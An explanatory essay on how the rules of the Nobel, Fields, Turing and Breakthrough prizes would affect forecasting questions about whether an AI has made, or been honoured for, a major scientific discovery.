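# Scientific prize rules as tests of whether AI has made a major discovery

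## Why AI milestones are tied to scientific prizes

In forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is an event that people agree in advance to treat as a sign of how far the technology has come. A famous one came in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. For science, forecasters and researchers often choose winning a Nobel Prize as the milestone. They reason that if an AI won one, nobody could deny that AI can do science at the highest level.

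To forecast a milestone, people also need a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Without one, the question "Will an AI win a Nobel Prize by 2040?" is ambiguous. In 2024, the physics prize went to pioneers of neural networks, and half of the chemistry prize went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Probably neither award counts, because both honoured people for building AI rather than an AI itself, a distinction that Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* also draws. But the one-line question doesn't specify this, so two careful readers could resolve it differently.

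AI milestones are tied to scientific prizes mostly because scientific importance is very hard to define, and a prize leaves that judgement to experts who have no stake in anyone's bet about AI. Very few people ever win these prizes. The winners are announced publicly on a known date, so whoever resolves the question in 2040 only has to read a press release.

The date of a prize is of limited use to forecasters because it records when a committee made its decision, which can be long after the discovery. Grove (2026) notes in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* that Omar Yaghi shared the 2025 chemistry prize for research from the 1990s. With a similar lag, a forecaster who waits for an AI discovery to win a prize would learn what AI could do decades earlier.

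### The four awards

Alfred Nobel set up the Nobel Prizes in his 1895 will. Each year the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences picks the winners in physics and chemistry, and the Nobel Assembly at the Karolinska Institute picks those in physiology or medicine. The 2026 prize money was 12 million Swedish kronor, about $1.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026). Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, which matters more for AI than it used to.

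The Fields Medal partly fills that gap. The International Mathematical Union gives it every four years to a few younger mathematicians for outstanding work. The latest round was in 2026, so the next is due in 2030.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives the Turing Award each year for contributions of lasting importance to computing. People often call the award the Nobel Prize of computer science.

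The Breakthrough Prizes are the newest of the four awards and pay the most, at $3 million each. A foundation backed by Yuri Milner, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology billionaires gives them every year in the life sciences, fundamental physics and mathematics.

### Where the idea of an AI laureate comes from

Much of the discussion of an AI Nobel goes back to Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist at Sony. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), Kitano proposed a "grand challenge", a public goal ambitious enough to advance a whole research field. He had already set one with RoboCup, a competition whose organisers want a team of robots to beat the football World Cup holders by 2050. His new challenge was to build an AI system that makes major discoveries in biomedical science, "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond."

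Kitano complained that scientific discovery still runs like a cottage industry. Biomedical researchers publish over a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read, and they rely on intuition to decide what to test. He proposed using brute force instead, with a machine that would generate and check as many hypotheses as it could, including far-fetched ones. Choosing the right question would then matter less, because the machine would cover nearly all of them. Brute force had already worked in chess, where early AI researchers had thought it hopeless.

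The English paper sets no deadline for this challenge, but a Japanese article that Kitano published in March 2016 sets one of 2050. A translation appears in Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues, *Proposals from Visionary Council*, a set of suggestions for a Japanese government research programme. There Kitano also defended his wording, in much the same terms a forecaster would use. He argued that a target of "AI which makes scientific discoveries" gives nobody a clear idea of the level, whereas anybody can grasp "Nobel-Prize-worthy." The word "autonomously" rules out a system that merely analyses data well, and a fixed year helps planners set intermediate steps.

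Five years later, Kitano (2021) gave the fullest version of this idea in *Nobel Turing Challenge*. He combined the Nobel Prize with the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a human. He called for AI scientists that would work autonomously to "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050."

On balance, Kitano wanted a discovery worthy of the Nobel Prize and used the medal to make people pay attention, although that sentence alone suggests he wanted the medal itself. A few paragraphs later, he calls winning a "symbolic target" that shows the level of discovery he has in mind, and he says the value lies in the machines rather than in any award. He then restates the goal as having AI scientists make some discoveries significant enough to be worthy of the Nobel Prize or beyond. The Japanese article includes the blunter remark that winning "is not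 the ultimate goal."

In a stranger test from the 2021 paper, Kitano would consider the challenge "practically achieved" once the Nobel committee is confused about who the recipient might be. He imagines a developer inventing a fictitious scientist with publications and a researcher ID, and he points to Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody knew who he was. The idea is fun, but it's a poor resolution criterion because a team could pass by disguising its AI well, and outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a committee was confused.

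Kitano wants an AI system to produce a continuous flow of great discoveries, while the Nobel committees ask for only one. He also wants the system to choose its own research topics and explain why its findings matter.

Versions of the challenge differ slightly on how much human help the system may have. Scientific American gives the wording as "fully or highly autonomously." The 2021 paper has "highly autonomously" in one place and "autonomously" in another. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), a notice for a talk on the challenge, has "highly (if not fully) autonomous." King, Kitano and colleagues chose "highly" in *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, which followed a workshop in October 2023.

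Whether a criterion says "fully" or "highly" autonomous could decide a bet. Kitano himself doubted that complete autonomy is achievable, because the owner's intentions will always influence how the system runs. He also declined to call the pioneering robot scientists Adam and Eve autonomous. They ran their own experiments on yeast genes and candidate drugs, but people had chosen the problem and designed the process in detail, so he classed them as highly automated. A criterion that requires full autonomy might therefore never be met, while one that requires high autonomy needs a threshold, which none of these versions gives. The autonomy condition is the part of a criterion that sets this threshold.

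The later statements also do not require an actual Nobel Prize. The Stockholm declaration refers to "Nobel-quality" discoveries, and the page for Carnegie Mellon University's *3rd Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*, held in July 2023, expresses hope for major discoveries, some of which "may be worthy of the Nobel Prize."

### When people expect it

The Scientific American article, which first ran in *Nature* in October 2025, includes two dated predictions. Sam Rodriques, who heads the San Francisco research lab FutureHouse, said that AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel "by 2030 at the latest." Ross King of the University of Cambridge, who led the work on Adam and helps to organise the challenge, was almost certain that AI systems will become good enough to win Nobel Prizes. He was unsure whether it would take 10 years or 50, which puts the date between 2035 and 2075. Neither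 predicted that a committee would give an AI the medal.

Others in the same article were doubtful. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agreed that AI can speed science up but said it was hype to suggest that a machine could make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists. He thought that AI systems, whose only access to the world is through data, would struggle to ask new questions about it. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California thought such discoveries would remain far off unless researchers put more effort into systems that can examine and adjust their own reasoning. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents, which completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time but completed a whole project, from idea to written report, only 1% of the time.

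Downey's numbers describe the systems of 2025 and are a bad guide to those of late 2026. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. It is hard to think of a more sought-after result in mathematics, but the proof does not resolve Rodriques's prediction, at least on a strict reading, because Nobel's will did not establish a prize for mathematics.

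Nobel laureates also disagree. Grove interviewed several around the time of their annual meeting in Lindau, Germany, in July 2026. Michael Levitt, who won the chemistry prize in 2013, said that AI had gone from junior research assistant to the equivalent of a colleague, and he expects robots to carry out all experiments in less than ten years. Craig Mello, who won the medicine prize in 2006, thought that AI might eventually run entire research programmes without human input.

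Yaghi's view was harder to classify. He does not expect AI to matter more than the humans involved in prizewinning research, and said, "That won't happen in my lifetime." But with ChatGPT's help, his laboratory took two weeks to make a crystal more ordered than any that researchers had reported before, which he would once have expected to take years.

Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, argued that making a discovery includes seeing that it matters and convincing everyone else. He pointed out that the Vikings reached America first, but the world carried on as before. Walter Gilbert, a 1980 chemistry laureate, worried about errors in the models' output. He also worried that researchers who follow the same models to the same questions would miss the unexpected results that lead to big discoveries. In December, two of the 2026 medicine laureates said that AI can lead to discoveries if researchers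 use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely, according to AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026).

Some of these people are forecasting different things. Levitt discussed automated laboratories, Yaghi whether AI will outweigh its human partners, and Hell who recognises a finding's importance. Levitt and Yaghi could both be right. Some of the disagreement is real, such as that between Mello and Hell, but much of it would disappear if everyone used the same resolution criterion.

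### The prize as an event and the prize as a standard

"An AI wins a Nobel Prize" can mean two things. A literal criterion requires the prize-awarding body to name an AI system as the winner. An equivalent-standard criterion requires only that an AI make a discovery as important as those the prize rewards, no matter who, if anyone, receives the prize for it.

Cristianini, in *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, also separates the legal question of whether a machine can receive a prize from the question of whether its work can be good enough. Nobel's will refers to "the person who made the most important discovery," but the peace prize can go to organisations, so the word "person" may be open to a broader reading. On the quality of the work, a common objection is that AI only screens huge numbers of candidates, which is drudgery and not insight. Cristianini answers that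 people also found the malaria drug artemisinin and the early antibacterial drug prontosil through systematic screening, and both discoveries led to Nobel Prizes.

Suppose that in 2031 an AI system works out how Alzheimer's disease begins, having picked the question and planned the experiments itself. In 2048 the Nobel Assembly awards the prize to the two people who ran the laboratory. The milestone would still be unmet under the literal criterion, and a forecaster who had predicted the science perfectly would lose a bet that used it. The equivalent-standard criterion would have been met in 2031, or whenever the judges accepted that the finding was important enough.

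An AI could plausibly make a major discovery and the prize still go to humans. Scientific American reports that only living people, organisations and institutions can currently receive a Nobel, and the Nobel statutes give the details of that rule. Kitano expects the humans who run an AI scientist to keep the intellectual property and answer for the results, which makes them the obvious candidates for the medal. A question that asks literally whether an AI will win a prize is therefore largely a forecast about whether a prize-awarding body will change its rules. An AI could also win without making a major discovery, because a foundation that wanted publicity could rewrite its rules and honour an AI for fairly modest work.

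The equivalent-standard criterion addresses what most people want to know, but it gives up much of what made the prize attractive. There may be no announcement, fixed date or disinterested committee, and people will argue about what "as important as" means. Kitano concedes that no rigid method exists for estimating the significance of a discovery, and that citation counts may favour whatever is popular in the short term. A criterion that doesn't require the prize itself therefore needs another judge, preferably chosen before the discovery is made.

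## Who can receive a Nobel Prize under its statutes

No Nobel rule mentions AI. An AI can't win at present because of wording about people that is more than a century old, but it is less restrictive than most summaries suggest.

The rules on who may receive a Nobel Prize, as distinct from what work deserves one, come from three sources. The first is Alfred Nobel's will. The Nobel Foundation, the private body that manages his fortune, also has statutes that quote the will and settle points it left open. Finally, each prize-awarding body has its own special regulations. The statutes don't seem to have changed recently. The Nobel Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists no amendment to the text that was online in January 2025, and in August 2026 the Nobel Prize's official website still quoted section 10 in the same words.

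### "The person who"

In his will, Nobel left one part of his fund's income to "the person who shall have made the most important discovery or invention" in physics, and he used nearly the same phrase for chemistry and medicine. This clause bars an AI because a person, in ordinary English, is a human being, though neither the will nor the statutes define the word.

The shortened Swedish version of Alfred Nobel's will in the Nobel Prize Museum's *Testamentet* (2019) gives each science prize to "den, som", which means "the one who", and does not use the word "person". A newer English version, *Alfred Nobel's will*, keeps "the person who" and adds that the prize should go to "the worthiest person."

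The phrase "the one who" made a discovery in Nobel's will gives only weak support for an AI laureate, because he obviously had people in mind. Swedish speakers normally use the original phrase, "den som", of people. Nobel also called the winner "he" a few lines later and told the prize-awarding bodies to ignore the candidates' nationality, which a machine doesn't have. But a dictionary couldn't settle whether "den som" excludes a machine, so a committee would have to argue about what Nobel intended. He also didn't choose his words with much legal care. He wrote the will without lawyers, whom he was rumoured to hate, and according to the Library of Congress (2015) it left much to be desired as a legal document. No institution existed to receive the money, so his executors had to set one up.

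In law, "person" can mean more than a human being. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) called a foundation a "juridisk person", or legal person, in *HFD 2019 ref. 64* (2019). Under the Swedish *Foundations Act* (1994), a foundation can acquire rights, take on obligations and bring cases to court. An AI system can do none of these things in its own name, so the legal term covers companies and foundations but not the AI systems they run. If a country made AI systems legal persons, the prize-awarding bodies would face the hard question of whether one could receive a prize, even if the Nobel rules had not changed.

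A better argument for flexibility is that the Foundation has already departed a long way from Nobel's words. He wrote of one person, and of work done "during the preceding year." Under the statutes, three people can share a prize, an organisation can receive one if the prize-awarding body agrees, and old work qualifies if its significance has only recently become clear. But these departures are all written into the statutes, and a committee would be taking a much bolder step if it decided on its own that a machine is a person.

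### The posthumous rule

Scientific American gave the usual summary of the rules, that only living people, organisations and institutions can receive a Nobel. "Living" and "people" come from separate rules. The first comes from section 4: "Work produced by a person since deceased shall not be considered for an award." This clause excludes only work by people who have died. It doesn't apply to an AI, which has never been alive in the relevant sense, so removing the clause would not make an AI any more eligible.

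AI companies often withdraw a model within a few years, while the prize may come decades after the discovery. If a committee had already accepted that an AI counts as a person, someone might ask whether a withdrawn model counts as dead and is therefore ineligible. It probably doesn't, as long as the company has kept the model's files and could run it again.

The rules once allowed a prize to go to somebody who died after a valid nomination, according to an old private translation in a *Letter to May Wright Sewall*, an American peace campaigner. The Local names the two people who won posthumously under the earlier rules: the Swedish poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt, who received the literature prize in 1931, and Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general who died in a plane crash in 1961 and won the peace prize that year. The Foundation has since narrowed the exception to laureates who die between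 the announcement and the ceremony. The rules about who may win can therefore change, although this one became stricter.

*Ralph Steinman remains Nobel Laureate* (2011) explains how the Nobel Foundation applied the stricter rule that year. At 11.30 on 3 October, the Nobel Assembly announced that Steinman was one of three winners of the medicine prize. Three hours later it learned that he had died on 30 September. Read literally, section 4 ruled him out, because he was already dead when the Assembly decided. The Foundation's board met the same afternoon and let the award stand. It argued that the rule is meant to prevent deliberate posthumous awards. The Assembly had acted in good faith, so the case was closer to that of a laureate who dies before the ceremony.

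So the Foundation is willing to interpret a rule by its purpose, and can do so within hours. I expect this to help an AI less than it might seem, because the board excused a factual mistake, whereas an Academy that gave the physics prize to an AI would do so knowingly.

A supporter of AI eligibility could say that Nobel meant to reward benefit to humankind, whoever provides it. A sceptic could answer that the recipient must be somebody who can be rewarded, which is closer to what Nobel would have meant in 1895.

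The Steinman case also bears on Kitano's idea of a developer who invents a fictitious scientist. Suppose the Academy honours a Dr X in good faith, and X turns out to be an AI. Njølstad, then director of the Norwegian Nobel Institute, wrote in *Questions and answers on the Nobel Peace Prize* that neither the will nor the statutes mention any way to revoke a prize, and that no committee in Stockholm or Oslo has ever considered it. The award might therefore stand. More likely, the board would conclude that there had never been a laureate, because X never existed, whereas Steinman had been alive a few days earlier.

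### Three people, or an institution

Section 4 also limits a prize to three people, so an AI that isn't a person doesn't count toward the limit. If a committee did treat an AI as a person, the AI would compete with its human colleagues for one of the three places. This would be a small obstacle, no greater for the AI than for anyone else on a large team.

The last paragraph of section 4 lets each prize-awarding body decide whether its prize can go to "an institution or association." The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Special Regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* allow this. By the Nobel Foundation's count, 990 individuals and 28 organisations had received a Nobel Prize or the economics prize by the end of 2025. All 28 organisations won the peace prize.

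The equivalent rules for physics and chemistry, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, have no clause allowing or barring awards to institutions. A small difference in who may nominate suggests that the drafters expected only individual winners. Board members of organisations that have won the peace prize may nominate future winners, while the matching entry in the Academy's rules covers only "scientists who have been awarded the prize." But limiting the science prizes to individuals is a custom, and the Academy has the power to depart from it.

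### Nomination, the lecture and secrecy

Section 7 hinders an AI only slightly. A candidate needs a written nomination from a qualified nominator before 1 February, and the ban on applying on one's own behalf applies equally to humans.

Finding a nominator for an AI system should be easy. For physics and chemistry, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences accepts nominations from its members, members of the two Nobel committees, past winners of its prizes, and physics and chemistry professors at Nordic universities. It also accepts them from professors at six or more other universities it selects, and from other scientists it invites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, is therefore a qualified nominator, and the statutes do not bar him from nominating one of his company's AI systems.

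Getting nominated is even easier for the peace prize, because any member of a national parliament or government can submit a nomination. News that an AI is up for a Nobel Peace Prize might mean only that one politician nominated it, so nomination is a poor milestone for forecasters.

Under section 9, the laureate receives a cheque, a diploma and a gold medal on 10 December. If the laureate doesn't cash the cheque by 1 October of the following year, the money goes back into the Foundation's restricted funds. An AI has no bank account of its own, but it could lose the money without losing the prize. Jean-Paul Sartre declined the literature prize in 1964 and is still on the list of laureates.

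Section 9 of the statutes requires laureates to give a lecture "whenever this is possible," and the Nobel Foundation points out that this is the only task the statutes require of them. Laureates don't have to attend the ceremony. María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader who won the 2025 peace prize, reached Oslo too late for hers, so her daughter delivered the speech. The lecture requirement doesn't rule out an AI, which could probably give a decent lecture.

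Section 10 matters more to whoever has to resolve a forecast, because it keeps nominations, evaluations and disagreements among the members of a prize-awarding body secret. The body may open its papers to historians only after at least 50 years. The Academy adds that material about a named person's research stays closed during that person's lifetime. If a professor nominated an AI together with its 35-year-old developer in 2030, the developer's part of the file would stay closed until at least 2080, and longer if the developer lived past 85. If the Academy turned an AI down, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had found the science weak or the candidate ineligible.

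The other half of section 10 would help an AI, because nobody can appeal against an award. If the Academy named an AI as a laureate, a losing candidate who thought this violated Nobel's will could do little about it. In medicine, the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet votes by secret ballot and needs only a simple majority. Members draw lots if there is a tie, so chance could in theory decide whether an AI becomes a laureate.

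Outsiders can put some pressure on the prize-awarding bodies, however. The Nobel Foundation has "ultimate responsibility" for carrying out the intentions in the will, and critics can hold it to that. Peace Magazine's *A Norwegian or a Nobel peace prize?* (2012) gives a partisan account of one such dispute, over whether the Norwegian committee was honouring peace in general when Nobel had meant opponents of militarism. After four years, the dispute led to an order in 2012. Critics would have a much simpler complaint if a prize went to an AI.

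### Three ways around the word "person"

An advocate might describe the AI as an institution or association. Thousands of AI agents that divide up a research problem and check each other's work look somewhat like a research institute. But an institution exists in law separately from its equipment, and an AI system has no such legal existence, however much of the research it does.

The developer could get closer by setting up a foundation solely to run the AI. The foundation would be a legal person and, arguably, an institution, so the Academy could honour it without changing the statutes. The laureate would still be the foundation, which would normally have a human board, so a criterion that literally requires the AI to win would not be met. If the foundation and the AI had the same name, however, there could be a long dispute over whether it had been.

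A prize for the company that built the AI is more realistic. Section 4 lets the Academy honour institutions, and being a business doesn't seem to disqualify one, since Grameen Bank, a Bangladeshi lender, shared the 2006 peace prize with its founder, Muhammad Yunus. The statutes would allow a physics prize for Google DeepMind, although it would break with more than a century of custom. Such a prize would produce headlines about AI winning a Nobel, so a resolution criterion should specify whether a developer's prize counts.

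The remaining possibility is that a human laureate could share the prize with a machine. A similar case arose on 15 January 2026, when Machado gave her medal to Donald Trump at the White House. The Norwegian Nobel Institute replied the next day that the title stays with the original winner even if the medal changes hands (Ford, 2026, *Title 'inseparably' linked to person, Nobel Institute says*).

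The Foundation then issued its own statement on 18 January, quoted in News First's *Nobel Body Reaffirms Prize Integrity Rules* (2026). It cited Nobel's will, under which the prizes go to those who "have conferred the greatest benefit to humankind" and only certain bodies may award them. Because a laureate isn't one of those bodies, the Foundation concluded that a prize cannot "be passed on or further distributed," and, according to TheWrap's *Nobel Doubles Down on No-Sharing Peace Prize Stance After Machado Gift* (2026), not even symbolically.

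A chemist would therefore not make an AI a laureate by handing it her medal in Stockholm or calling it her co-winner in her lecture. The statement doesn't rule out the Academy naming a human and an AI together, as the Norwegian committee named Yunus and Grameen Bank. But Grameen Bank was eligible in its own right, and an AI would have to be too, even if it shared the prize with a human.

More modestly, the Academy could mention the AI in its official reason for honouring the humans. No rule prevents this, and it would acknowledge the machine's part in the work, but it wouldn't meet a criterion that literally requires the AI to receive the prize.

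### How the rules could change

Under section 23, any prize-awarding body, the trustees who represent those bodies, or the Foundation's board can propose an amendment to the statutes. If the board or a prize-awarding body makes the proposal, the trustees give their opinion. The prize-awarding bodies then vote. The Academy of Sciences has two votes, and the Nobel Assembly, the Swedish Academy and the Norwegian Nobel Committee have one each. The board may adopt a proposal only if it gets at least three of the five votes.

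The Academy of Sciences thus needs the support of one other body to get an amendment through this stage. The other three could also outvote it if they all agreed, but a proposal that affects only one body's interests needs that body's approval. The Academy of Sciences could therefore presumably veto an amendment that opened only physics and chemistry to AI. An amendment covering every prize would also open the literature prize to AI, and the Swedish Academy might have strong views about that. After the vote, the board still has to adopt the change.

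Even if the statutes were amended to allow an AI winner, Nobel's will might still prevent it. Section 23 covers amendments to "these statutes", and the will isn't one of the Foundation's own rules. Nobel's heirs, at least, are unlikely to be an obstacle. In an 1898 settlement, they gave up every right to protest against later explanations of the will or additions to it. They kept a few conditions, such as that each prize must be awarded at least once every five years and that nobody may divide it into more than three, but none of these conditions requires a human winner.

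Swedish law is stricter. As Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2021 ref. 31* (2021) explains, a foundation's purpose is supposed to last, and changing it takes permission from a government agency called Kammarkollegiet. Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen repeated in a later case that a board may not change, cancel or set aside the founder's provisions without that permission. (The English version of the Academy's regulations names the National Board of Trade instead, which is probably a mistranslation.)

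Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2014 ref. 7* (2014) sets out the legal test for permission to change a provision. Changed circumstances must have made the provision impossible to follow, obviously useless or obviously contrary to the founder's intentions. A change of purpose also requires exceptional reasons. An application to replace "person" with "person or machine" would probably fail, because the Foundation can follow Nobel's instruction as long as people keep making important discoveries.

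The test could have a different result if AI made nearly all the important discoveries. There might then be no "person who" made the most important discovery in physics, and the Academy would have to honour lesser human work or withhold the money. The Foundation could plausibly argue that it could no longer follow the will as written. The legal case for an AI laureate would become strong only when AI's ability to do science was already obvious without a Nobel Prize.

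The Nobel Foundation may be able to avoid the test. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court noted in 2019 that a founder can reserve a power to amend a foundation's rules without official permission, and the Nobel Foundation might argue that section 23 is such a power. It could also leave the will alone and add a sentence to the statutes explaining that "person" includes an AI system, much as section 2 explains "the preceding year." Nobody has tried this, so it is uncertain whether the authorities would accept the sentence as an explanation or treat it as a change of purpose.

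### Which outcomes are possible

The table lists an award to an AI by name as needing a rule change, though the case is hard to classify. The Academy could in theory announce such an award next October on an extremely generous reading of "the one who", and nobody could appeal. But the Academy has put its earlier departures from the will into writing, so it would almost certainly want an amendment first.

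| Outcome | What it would take | Is the AI a laureate? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI nominates itself | Impossible under section 7 | No |
| A human laureate gives the prize, or a share of it, to an AI | Impossible, because the title stays with the original winner | No |
| The Academy or the Nobel Assembly names an AI as a winner | A rule change: three of five votes, the board's agreement and possibly official permission | Yes |
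| The Academy gives a science prize to an AI company, or to a foundation that runs an AI | A generous reading: the Academy decides under section 4 that institutions are eligible | No |
| The Academy mentions an AI in its reason for honouring humans | No change and no special reading | No |

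## How the Fields, Turing and Breakthrough rules differ

A Fields Medal or a Turing Award would be no easier for an AI to win than a Nobel Prize. The Breakthrough Prizes are more flexible because those in physics and the life sciences can go to whole collaborations. The table compares the four awards, and none of the rules or calls for nominations it is based on mentions AI as a possible winner.

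| | Nobel science prizes | Fields Medal | Turing Award | Breakthrough Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it | "The person who" made the discovery | An individual mathematician | "An individual" with lasting technical contributions to computing | Physics and life sciences: people or collaborations. Mathematics: one person |
| How many may share it | Up to three | Nobody shares a medal, but two to four people each get one | No limit in the call; never more than three so far | Physics: any number. Life sciences: no stated limit. Mathematics: a split only in exceptional cases |
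| Age limit | None | 40th birthday no earlier than 1 January of the award year | None in the call | None |
| Who may nominate | Past winners, certain professors and people the awarding body invites | No list of qualified nominators on the medal's official page | Anyone | Anyone |
| Self-nomination | Banned | Probably discouraged | Contrary to the advice in the call | Banned |
| How often | Every year | Every four years, next in 2030 | Every year | Every year, plus special physics prizes at any time |
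| Deceased candidates | Excluded, unless a winner dies after the announcement | No clause on the official page | No clause in the call | No clause in the rules |
| Groups | Possible if the awarding body agrees, but only the peace prize has gone to organisations | No | No clause in the call | Yes, except in mathematics |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The Fields Medal

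The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medal* page limits the prize to mathematicians whose 40th birthday falls on or after 1 January of the year in which the International Congress of Mathematicians meets. People usually describe it as a prize for mathematicians under 40, which is slightly wrong. Candidates for the 2026 Congress had to be born on or after 1 January 1986, so a winner could already be 40 at the ceremony. Because the Congress meets every four years, the rule is harsher for some people than for others. A mathematician born on 1 January 1990 can still win in 2030, aged 40, while one born a day earlier had a last chance in July 2026, aged 36.

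The committee must choose at least two medallists, with a strong preference for four, which has been the maximum since 1966.

The Union announced the 2026 medals on 23 July, about four months before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can receive a Fields Medal for that proof, or for any other that mathematicians found with AI that autumn, until the 2030 Congress. The answer to a forecasting question about whether one of these proofs will win a Fields Medal by the end of 2029 is therefore already no.

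Work from early 2030 could also miss that Congress, because the committee has to decide some time before the ceremony. The International Mathematical Union's *Report of the IMU ad hoc committee for prizes and medals* (2016) mentions an argument that the committee decides too early and could hold its final meeting as late as one or two months before the ceremony.

The Fields Medal's age limit means almost nothing for an AI, which has no birth date. Even if a committee counted from a model's release date, today's systems would stay eligible until the 2060s. But the limit matters a lot for the people working with the AI. A 45-year-old who guides an AI to a great proof can't win, so whether AI-assisted mathematics appears among the Fields medallists could depend on the age of the person running the model.

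The medal is also for "the promise of future achievement", a more awkward condition for an AI. A committee can reasonably guess what a 35-year-old mathematician will do next, but it's unclear whether a successor model's work would count as the original AI's future achievement.

The lack of a Fields Medal is weak evidence that a proof was unimportant, even when a human found it. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, two months after he turned 40, and never received the medal. One of the eight members of the 2016 committee wanted to treat 40 as a guideline, which would have let Wiles win, but the others wanted to keep the strict age limit.

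The same committee considered whether collaborators should be able to share a medal. Its example of an "extremely exceptional case" was several mathematicians, perhaps including some over 40, who together prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even then, the committee didn't want to change the guidelines in advance. It expected the Union's president to consult other officers and former presidents about a shared medal, and left open whether anyone had the right to overrule the published guidelines. The committee's example is close to the case that AI has now produced, but it didn't consider a team of one mathematician and an AI.

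The committee agreed unanimously that Fields Medals reward individuals and that nobody should share one. One argument against sharing, listed in its appendix, is that the Union's prizes are "for people, not particular pieces of work." This makes the medal a poor measure of a discovery. If Alpöge were young enough to win in 2030, that year's committee would have to judge him as a mathematician, including his promise, and might decide that Claude had done too much of the work. Its decision would reflect its opinion of Alpöge more than the importance of the proof.

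The International Mathematical Union's *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award* exclude machines much more clearly. They make "all living, natural persons" eligible for this lifetime prize, which has no age limit. A natural person is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company or a foundation. The Fields page has no such phrase, but this is weak evidence that the Union chose to leave the Fields Medal open to machines. The Fields rule about a 40th birthday makes sense only for humans, and the Chern wording continues "regardless of age or vocation", which suggests that the drafters wanted to let more people in.

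The Chern statutes also strongly discourage self-nomination, forbid nominators from telling the candidate, and let the committee consider people whom nobody has nominated. The Fields committee probably works much the same way. The Union keeps the names of the committee's members, except the chair, secret until the Congress, then publishes the full list. The 2026 list includes three people who withdrew because of a conflict of interest. Outsiders can therefore check a committee for ties to an AI company only after it has decided.

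### The Turing Award

The Turing Award comes closer to honouring a particular achievement, but it isn't a prize for a single discovery either. Under the call for nominations that the University of Guelph reproduces, the award goes to "an individual" who has made lasting technical contributions to computing, though pairs and trios have often won.

A Turing Award nominee needs a "particular outstanding and trend-setting technical achievement" as the principal claim to the award, and the committee also considers the long-term influence of their work. An older call in Communications of the ACM, from when the prize was $250,000 rather than $1 million, has almost the same wording. The rule requires one main achievement, but that achievement can be very broad. The citation for Stephen Cook's 1982 award named a single 1971 paper that laid the foundations for NP-completeness, the theory of why certain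 problems seem so hard for computers. The 2025 award went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for helping to establish the foundations of quantum information science, a field they had been building for more than 40 years.

Suppose an AI settled the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof would undoubtedly be outstanding, but whether it was trend-setting would depend on how computer scientists used it over the following decade, and the Turing Award committee might well wait to find out. A forecaster who used the award as a milestone would be predicting the proof's influence as well as its discovery.

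The requirement for a principal achievement could also count against the kind of AI scientist Kitano has in mind. An AI that made fifty good discoveries in fifty areas of computing might change the field more than any living researcher, yet have no single achievement that a nominator could name as the principal one.

Anyone may nominate a candidate for the Turing Award, according to the University of Illinois' *Turing Award* page, so getting nominated isn't the obstacle. ACM's *Call for Nominations* (2025) explains that people who seem to deserve one of its awards usually miss out because nobody nominated them. The best nominator is a recognised member of the field from a different organisation, which makes an AI company's staff a poor choice to nominate its model and would make an AI a worse choice to nominate itself. Nominators must also declare whether they know of anything the candidate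 has done that violates ACM's code of ethics, which could be an awkward question about some AI systems. Google pays for the prize, so giving it to a Google model would look terrible.

The call has no age limit. In its guide to setting up a new award, ACM recommends basing any limit on time since a candidate's last degree, or time in the career, rather than on physical age. Neither measure would be easier to apply to an AI than the Fields Medal's rule about a candidate's 40th birthday.

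### The Breakthrough Prizes

The Breakthrough Prize Foundation has separate rules for each of its three fields. The physics *Rules* allow "any number of people" to share a prize. The life sciences *Rules* allow the selection committee to award a prize to several people, "including to collaborations", and divide the money among them. A nominator can also put forward a whole group for a single breakthrough, an option the Breakthrough Prize (2023) presented as new that year.

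The foundation used this freedom in 2025, when it gave the physics prize to more than 13,000 researchers on four experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 2026 it gave the prize to the Muon g-2 Collaborations at CERN, Brookhaven National Laboratory and Fermilab, which spent decades measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. On the Breakthrough Prize list of laureates, the collaborations' name appears where a person's name normally would.

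In mathematics, by contrast, the Breakthrough Prize's *Rules* provide for one prize a year, for "a single person's contribution", and the committee may split it only in exceptional circumstances, when the work was joint. The foundation's rules are therefore least flexible in the field where AI has had its most famous successes.

Timing is also a problem at the Breakthrough Prize for the proofs of autumn 2026, though a smaller one than at the Fields Medal. Nominations for the 2027 prizes closed on 17 July 2026 (Breakthrough Prize, 2026), so these proofs would normally have to wait for the 2028 prize. The physics committee can award a special prize at any time without nominations, but the mathematics rules have no such clause.

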